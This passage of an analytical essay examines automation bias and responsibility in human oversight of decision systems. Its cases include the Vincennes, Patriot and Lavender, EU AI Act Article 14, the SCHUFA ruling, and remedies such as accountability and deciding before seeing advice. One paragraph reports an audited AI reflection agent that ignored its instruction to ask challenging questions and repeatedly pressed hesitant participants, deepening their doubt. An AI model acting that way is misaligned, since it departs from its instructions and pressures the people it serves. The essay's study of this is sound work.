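Cummings blames the display of the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with control of the weapons. The display didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nearly the opposite explanation, that people trusted Aegis too much. By its account, the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian but did not object, because their captains assumed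 that the *Vincennes* had better information.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's data tapes showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner, which climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian code throughout. But when it was about 15 miles away, a sailor began telling the command team that it was descending. Fogarty concluded that if the captain, Will Rogers, had used only the system's information, he "might not have engaged".

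The equipment did contribute to the mistake. The commanders' large screens could not show altitude, and the device that read aircraft identification signals did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. One operator left the device aimed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military plane on the ground, and he took that plane's signal for the airliner's. Fogarty recommended that the navy look into fixing both problems.

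But the crew could have found the right altitude. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had it on the console in front of him, and General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, noted that a quick look would have shown it increasing, but the adviser didn't look. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable, so he was deferring to his shipmates rather than to Aegis. Another officer jumped up and said the plane might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

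It is still unclear why the sailor reported a descent. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that, once he was sure the plane was an F-14, stress led him to distort the figures to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty thought he might also have confused altitude with range. Cox, the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* (2018) that the report was accurate but described a different aircraft. The computers had given the airliner a new track number, and when Rogers asked about the old one, he was told about an American jet descending towards its carrier. If Cox is right, the system's design deserves more of the blame than the inquiry gave it.

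Most of the evidence for deference to Aegis comes from outside the *Vincennes*. According to Cox, David Carlson, the captain of the frigate *Sides*, judged that the plane was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. Carlson's own account differs slightly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he recalled that he "wondered aloud in disbelief" when the *Vincennes* announced it would fire, but did not think to press for another check of the plane's identity. He mostly blamed the cruiser's aggressiveness.

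The encyclopedia's second ship is harder to identify. The only other American warship nearby was the *Montgomery*, which never picked up the airliner on radar, according to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry. A better second example is Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who was aboard his flagship and agreed to the attack partly because he had confidence in Aegis. He had no usable data link to check what the *Vincennes* told him. The people who trusted Aegis too much therefore couldn't see its data and were relying on what they supposed it had shown someone else.

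Nobody on the *Vincennes* seems to have used the machine as an excuse. Aegis did not identify the plane or recommend firing, and Rogers told his superiors the next day that "I and I alone am fully responsible" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew even a private letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser. They had some reason to be lenient, because Rogers had less than four minutes' warning in the middle of a gun battle. But Cox notes that Rogers had violated standing orders by entering Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats, and that some fellow officers thought he had created his own emergency. Van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility covers earlier choices of this kind.

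### Patriot

Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Cummings dates the war to 2004), its software wrongly classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on radar and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot crews went along with the classifications and shot down both planes, killing three airmen. Cummings reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and admitted they lacked training.

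The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. Instead, Patriot engaged enemy missiles nine times, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

When there are thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, a large share of shots can be mistaken even if the software almost never misclassifies an aircraft. The two planes were about one in 20,000 of the allied flights, but they made up 18% of the engagements by American units. Hawley (2007) counts only 11 such engagements in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report on how the army designed Patriot around its operators.

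The operators had little chance of knowing this. Army tests had revealed the classification problem, but Hawley found that the operators' training never covered it. They learned through rote drills in a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the army often put inexperienced people in the key positions.

Patriot crews came much closer than most doctors do to van den Hoven's epistemic niche. They could not inspect the classification or query the software about it, they had seconds to decide, and the software contained faults they didn't know about. If anyone failed in a duty to make it safe to rely on the software, it was mainly the army, which had the test results. Hawley agrees that the crews do not deserve most of the blame. They largely did what the army had taught them, and he traces the failure to decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

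An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". The briefing attributes this apparent deskilling to narrow training, not to reliance on the software.

The Defense Science Board sensibly recommended giving operators more control, but an operator who waits to make sure may let a missile through. Patriot also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. More control helps only if operators have information that could justify a veto. In 2003, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft worked very badly, and the board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other units. Even with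 a full minute to decide, an operator might have had no good reason to doubt the screen.

### Following random advice

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this kind of deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers saw a quick series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said which it showed and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their minds. They usually did so when it disagreed. They were right about 70% of the time before the advice and about 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance.

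The volunteers were civilians and had only a fading memory of the image, so they could easily doubt themselves. But the cadets and officers in *Split-Second Decisions* also followed wrong AI recommendations, including some obviously wrong ones.

Holbrook's experiments did not include a human adviser, so they don't show that people defer more to machines than to other people. The American cadets who chose between soldiers' and civilians' lives changed their answers about as often in response to a human assistant as to a robot. On the *Vincennes*, a sailor who was wrong had more influence than the computer, which was right. Officers under pressure may simply follow whichever advice sounds confident.

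### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for assassination. The report said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen each person or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target to make sure it was a man. They did this knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. West Point's Lieber Institute, citing the same report, says Lavender made at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war.

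If this account is right, what the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Checking that a target is male catches an error only if the system has marked a woman. It would not reveal that the system had wrongly linked a man to Hamas, even if an officer studied the same information for an hour. Twenty seconds with good evidence about what the man does might be more useful.

The IDF denies most of this. In its response to the *Guardian*, it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It denies using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It adds that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm from each strike.

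Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence against part of the denial. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence division, gave a presentation about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool learns from data on people the military already suspects, then searches the population for others who resemble them. A book by the unit's commander suggests that resemblances might include sharing a chat group with a suspect, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, as civilians fleeing a war often do.

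The presentation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military does not try to predict who is a militant, unless it had stopped using the tool. It does not show how carefully officers checked the results. Both accounts of the checking could be accurate, because the IDF describes what its directives require and +972's sources describe what officers did. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than with accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second figure therefore remains an allegation, though a serious one from people who say they did the work.

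### Quotas, tempo and approval

An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said of his superiors, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets". Sources also said that the military approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested that it was 90% accurate. Human Rights Watch reports that officers set the score above which the system marks someone as a target. Pressure to provide more targets therefore gives them a reason to lower that score.

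Suppose that a system's scores are accurate probabilities, and that there are 1,000 people in each band of scores, with an average of 0.95 in the top band, 0.85 in the next and 0.75 in the third. (These figures are invented.)

| Names demanded | Lowest score accepted | Wrong names | Share of the list that is wrong | Share wrong among the last 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
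| 2,000 | 0.80 | 200 | 10% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 450 | 15% | 25% |

A sample from the list of 2,000 would show that the system was 90% accurate. If commanders then demanded 3,000 names, one in four of the added names would be wrong, even with the same software.

Setting the lowest acceptable score is a moral judgement, like setting the threshold for withdrawing life support. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.90 implies that killing a civilian by mistake is nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. At 0.70, it is only about 2.3 times as bad. A commander who asks for more names, and the officer who lowers the threshold to supply them, may never notice that they have given less weight to killing a civilian by mistake. The formula also leaves out bystanders. Fortune (2024) summarises a claim by +972's sources that the army was willing to kill 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant.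 The IDF says it does not assess such harm by category.

A longer list leaves less time for each name unless the military adds staff, but the reported volume alone does not explain a 20-second check. If Lavender produced 37,000 names in six weeks, or about 880 a day, ten analysts working ten hours a day could have spent nearly seven minutes on each. If officers spent only 20 seconds, the more likely reason is that their commanders had told them they didn't need to do more.

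Command approval also means that an officer who rejects a name is questioning a superior's decision as well as the computer's recommendation. If the superior wants a certain number of targets, somebody has to find a replacement. The officer may therefore accept a recommendation he doubts. Cigna's doctors allegedly worked under similar pressure, and in both cases telling people to trust the machine less would do little. Commanders could do more by counting a well-founded rejection as completed work and giving officers evidence that the system did not use.

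### Hiding responsibility or recording it

Critics worry that targeting software will let everyone involved deny responsibility for a death. The officer can say that he followed the system, the commander that officers checked every name, and the designer that people made the final decision. The software may also act as a moral buffer between the officer and the person he decides to kill. Human Rights Watch calls a related danger "digital dehumanization", meaning that people may become easier to harm once a system has reduced them to data points. This is plausible, but Human Rights Watch does not cite any measurement of the effect.

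Defenders reply that good software can prevent civilian deaths and leave records that make it easier to hold commanders to account. The *Vincennes* case supports both claims. Better use of the computer's data might have saved 290 people, and the tapes revealed errors in the crew's memories. Several crew members recalled that the plane was at about 7,800 feet when they fired, but it was at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing. It had passed 7,800 feet well before then and was next at that height as it fell, about half a minute after the first missile hit.

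Investigators could not recover what Rogers and two of his senior officers had done at their own displays, so the record was least complete for the people with the most authority. The tapes did not lead to any discipline. Records help most when people outside the chain of command can read them, and outsiders cannot read the records of the Israeli systems.

Software meant to protect civilians can also mislead. The Israeli military tracked mobile phones to monitor evacuation from each of 620 blocks of Gaza, and officers told journalists that this helped them decide what they could attack and with which weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had cut the power lines and that the fighting had badly damaged the phone network. A block full of people with dead phones could look empty. An officer who relied on the phone data might wrongly feel that he had taken care to spare civilians.

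The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has warned that officers under pressure may rely too heavily on such systems, and that a faster tempo may keep them from examining the information properly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), it asks armed forces to keep human judgement in decisions that endanger life, and to use AI to help people decide at a pace they can manage. This is hard with Patriot, because an incoming missile leaves little time to decide. It is much easier with a list of suspected militants. An alert that a suspect has come home may make a strike urgent, but officers can check beforehand whether he is a militant, if their commanders give them time.

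## Do rules that require human oversight keep responsibility with people?

Lawmakers usually respond to the erosion argument by requiring a person to stay in charge of the decision. California did this for health insurers, and the Red Cross wants armed forces to do it. Such a rule changes little if the person approves whatever the machine recommends, and she may take the blame for errors she had no means of catching.

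### What the EU's AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing credit, for policing and for many medical devices. In the European Commission's official text, *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

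Most of this list matches the usual conditions for moral responsibility. A doctor who understands a system's limits and is free to override it has few excuses for following bad advice. The clause on automation bias is weaker, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

An experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows that knowing an aid can be wrong may do little to stop people from following its mistakes. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Six times, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted. The students followed these recommendations 3.9 times on average, and only one student never did. They did so even though they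 underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

The aid also failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without it missed 0.2. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An employer who looked only at the totals would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would not see that the students had nearly stopped checking it.

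Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The supplier has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on workload, training and the working environment, which the hospital or agency controls. The Act does require that organisation to choose competent overseers. Still, a supplier might try to comply with an on-screen warning not to trust the system too much, and Skitka's students had already received a similar warning.

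Enforcement will be difficult too. A single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, since a careful person could have made the same mistake, and for many decisions nobody learns the right answer. A supplier worried about the rule could also design screens that encourage too much doubt. If the overseers resemble the bail judges whose overrides mostly did harm, that doubt would hurt the people they decide about. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both the supplier and the organisation accountable. This is more promising than a notice, but it depends on standards that had not yet appeared when they wrote.

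Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because people tend to make less effort in groups. But the rule does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers have judged it disproportionate, even though a false match in these settings can lead to detention.

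None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the rule for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the start date is August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Until then, researchers can judge the rule only by how people have behaved under similar arrangements.

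### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, mostly with a right to have a person intervene. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by adding a person at the end of the process.

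The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

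The court rejected this division of labour. The German judges who referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low. The court ruled that producing a score already counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

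This ruling is a good answer to one kind of evasion. It puts duties on the party that has the information without excusing the bank, which still chose to rely on the score. The ruling concerns legal duties rather than blame, but it fits the earlier point that those who control a system before anyone uses it should carry much of the responsibility.

The court did not say how strongly is too strongly. A high rate of agreement can't settle this, because people may reach the same conclusion as a tool without having seen its advice, as the judges in Dane County often did. A better test is how often the outcome would have changed if only the score had been different. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores. Regardless of who signed the refusal letters, the score changed the outcome in few cases if the bank would have refused 90% of the same people on their income and debts alone,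 but in most cases if it would have refused only 30%.

The law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments that would have weakened Article 22. A draft compromise among the member states dropped that part, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights group EDRi. The package was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026, EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* (2026).

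### Ben Green's objection

Human-oversight rules are now common. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on face recognition.

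Green argues that these policies require oversight that people mostly cannot provide reliably, and the great majority of the research he reviews supports this. He thinks this makes the policies worse than useless, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools. An agency asked about errors or bias can reply that a person checks every case. When a case goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame that person.

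The first part of this is a little too strong, since Allegheny County's call screeners caught many faulty scores. But the screeners had information of their own, which the policies Green criticises don't guarantee. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment had no such information and did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Real systems also gain credibility by being right, so overseers may become worse at catching errors as a system's record improves.

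Green's second claim is harder to test, since nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected without an oversight rule to cite. It is a plausible account of incentives, though. At Cigna, for example, the doctors' signatures made the process look like medical review.

He proposes that agencies should have to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. An agency should not use a tool that would violate rights or is poorly suited to the task, even with a person checking it. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the tool.

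Requiring evidence is sensible, and it puts the burden on the party best able to produce it. Public approval is less certain to help, because voters may approve a harsh tool, and their approval could legitimise a bad system just as a human signature does. Agencies also make many bad decisions without algorithms, and a slow approval process would let those continue. A fair version of Green's test would compare the tool and its overseer with what the agency does now.

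### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the person nearest the machine, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver instead. Critics of decision support mostly fear the opposite problem, that people will escape responsibility they ought to bear.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. At about 4 a.m., maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room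 showed that they were closed.

The operators then made things worse by switching off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. They had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they believed there was too much water. More than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed, but argues that the focus on them hid other people's choices. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had built a control room that did not show the operators what they needed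 to know.

The operators had the power to override the machine, and they used it, but they lacked the information to use it well. The arrangement would still have complied with a law that required only the power to override. This is why the parts of Article 14 about understanding a system and interpreting its output matter more than the requirement for a stop button.

Elish uses headlines and reports to show that people blamed the operators too much, but she does not show how often this happens. It isn't inevitable. The commission recommended better control-room design, and the army's own researcher put most of the blame for the Patriot shootdowns on people other than the crews.

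Whether a person is leaning on a crutch or serving as a crumple zone depends on what she could have done, and on whom others blame afterwards:

| | Others blame the user | Others accept that the machine decided |
|---|---|---|
| She had the information, time and freedom to disagree | Fair blame, if she was careless | Moral crutch |
| She lacked at least one of these | Moral crumple zone | Fair excuse, so the employer or designer has to answer |

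An intensive-care doctor who has two days to consider a prognosis and then tells the family that the score made the decision is using it as a crutch. A Patriot operator who had ten seconds to act and a faulty classification to go on would have been a crumple zone if the army had blamed him. Many cases fall between these two. Cigna's doctors, for example, allegedly had no time to review each claim, but they could have refused to work that way.

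A rule that requires human oversight without making it possible can encourage people to defer to the system and later misdirect blame. Because the rule puts someone "in the loop", her colleagues, and perhaps she herself, may assume before the decision that the system is safe. After an accident, the same rule identifies her as the person who approved the decision.

Observers may misjudge how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is far more capable than its user, she may correctly feel that she contributes little, while outsiders such as managers overestimate her contribution. They may then blame her for a bad outcome even though she was right to trust the system. The study suggests giving both sides figures on how much the person adds. A hospital could get these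 by comparing the system's results with and without doctors' review, though a doctor who learns that she adds nothing may reasonably ask why she has to sign off on the decision.

### Making people answer for their decisions

If oversight fails because people stop checking, one remedy is to tell them beforehand that they will have to explain themselves. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000, again with simulated flights. According to Cummings, people who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce, followed fewer wrong instructions, and performed better overall.

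Holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the errors, but holding them accountable for something narrower, such as how quickly they responded, did not. An insurer that holds its reviewers accountable for the number of cases they close should therefore not expect them to catch more of the software's mistakes.

In a smaller experiment, 52 students picked out targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

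*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in simulated flights with similar traps. Unlike with the students, telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots already answer to their airline and risk their own lives along with their passengers', so the prospect of an interview with a researcher may have added little pressure.

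The pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. This is some of the best evidence that feeling responsible affects what people do, not just how they feel afterwards. But it is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing.

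The bail judges facing re-election deferred more to harsh advice, which seems to contradict the student results. The results probably differ because the researchers could see every error in the simulator, while voters mostly see the errors of lenient judges. Accountability is likely to improve oversight only if the person has to answer for wrongly following the machine as well as for wrongly ignoring it.

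Accountability changed students' decisions, but imposing it on pilots did not change theirs. Pilots who felt more accountable did tend to make better decisions, but none of these studies shows that an organisation can make people feel accountable by announcing a rule.

### Machines that ask questions

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding a second program to challenge the doctor's reasoning. This "reflection machine" uses the patient's data, the first system's recommendation and the decision the doctor is about to make to generate questions, but gives no advice. It might ask about the weakest evidence for the decision, the strongest evidence for an alternative, or a test nobody has done.

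Their example is a 40-year-old man with more than a year of back pain. A real Dutch tool, which compares patients' questionnaires with past results, gave him a 28% chance of benefiting from surgery. The surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy, but the pain continued. A physiotherapist there noticed that his symptoms suggested a narrowed spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation he had no symptoms. A reflection machine might have asked the surgeon at the start why the pain spread to both legs when the man walked and stopped when he rested.

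That would have been a very good question, but the researchers chose it knowing the answer. Suppose 100 patients get advice against surgery and five of them have a condition surgery would cure. If the machine's questions lead the surgeon to scan 30 patients, including four of the five, 26 people have an unnecessary scan, which may well be worth it for four cures. The questions would be less worthwhile if they led to operations instead of scans, or if a surgeon who heard 100 of them a week began to dismiss them as doctors dismiss drug alerts.

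The reflection machine was still hypothetical in that paper. One of its designers, Fischer (2024), still calls the benefit a hypothesis in his summary, *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, but he reports tests of related ideas. Explaining a system's advice, the most popular remedy, made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. Showing doctors the evidence for and against a decision did not make them more accurate, although they liked being prompted to reflect. Rephrasing explanations as questions did improve people's judgement in one study. *First Impressions* (2026) cites another study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in predicting diabetes.

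These results suggest that questions can change decisions as well as the record of them, but the programs tested only resemble the proposed machine. The results also cover only accuracy or reliance, so they don't show whether a doctor who has answered the questions feels more responsible for what she does.

Someone also has to check that the machine asks good questions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an AI agent that guided people's reflection in a randomised trial. The agent was instructed to ask gently challenging questions but almost never did. When participants hesitated to decide, it tended to ask again. The more often it pressed them, the more they doubted their choice afterwards, and nothing else the agent did predicted any outcome.

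The participants weren't overseeing another machine, and a doctor's doubt about withdrawing treatment might be a good thing. But a hospital that bought such an agent to provide critical questions could easily get something that only looked like scrutiny. The paper recommends asking for a decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer. In medicine this would often mean continuing treatment and asking a colleague.

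### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler remedy is to require professionals to record their own decision before they see the machine's advice. Fischer cites experiments in which delaying the advice, or showing it only on request, reduced over-reliance. But people liked the most effective versions least, so doctors would probably not choose them if their hospital let them decide.

However, less reliance on AI isn't always better. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial, clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, some gave their own first, and some had only conventional resources.

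| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Own opinion first, then AI | 82% |
| AI opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two ways of using the AI could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher, with a wide range of uncertainty from about 1 to 16 points. An independent first opinion is most useful for catching an AI's mistakes, and this AI was already slightly better than the clinicians using it.

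Committing to an answer may also make people harder to persuade, for better or worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a reasoning problem differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after the researchers allowed for who was actually right. Suppose someone with a confidence of 2 would switch 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. At a confidence of 4 the odds fall to

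1.5 × 0.58² ≈ 0.50,

which means switching about a third of the time. This is helpful if confident people are usually right. The analysis covers only 27 people and was exploratory, so the exact figure means little.

Deciding first therefore changes decisions, but it doesn't reliably improve them. It does reliably give reviewers a record of what the doctor thought before the machine influenced her. That record also affects blame, since the mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Whether deciding first makes anyone feel more responsible is still unknown.

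The trial is a reason to show the advice first when a very accurate system is making a purely factual diagnosis. For moral questions, it is better for the doctor to decide before seeing the advice. A hospital could therefore show a patient's predicted chances immediately but withhold any recommendation about stopping treatment until the doctor has written down her own.

### Checking the checkers

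Agencies could also audit their overseers to find out whether oversight is working before someone gets hurt. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests don't suit a requirement like Article 14's. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists, but can't tell from the button whether anyone would press it at the right time. No published trial seems to have tested whether auditing overrides improves them.

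Auditing only overrides would add to the friction that already discourages them, and would miss the errors people approved. Auditing a random sample of approvals is fairer but slow. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, an auditor would have to review about 1,000 decisions to find 20 errors, and know the right answer in every case.

Planting the errors would be quicker. Over several months, a hospital could slip 20 old scans with known results and deliberately wrong AI readings into a radiologist's ordinary work. Someone should be ready to stop any of them from reaching a patient's file. The hospital should also include some old scans whose AI readings are surprising but correct, so that radiologists can't score well by rejecting everything unusual. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when.

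By itself, such an audit changes only the record. Knowing that any case could be a test might make staff check more carefully and so change their decisions, but that is a guess based on the accountability experiments, and it might not work on professionals any better than the warning to the pilots did. The audit is more reliably useful for deciding what to ask of the employer. If radiologists with three minutes per scan catch 16 of the 20 errors and those with 30 seconds catch 4, the hospital has to give them more time or stop telling patients that a doctor checks the machine.
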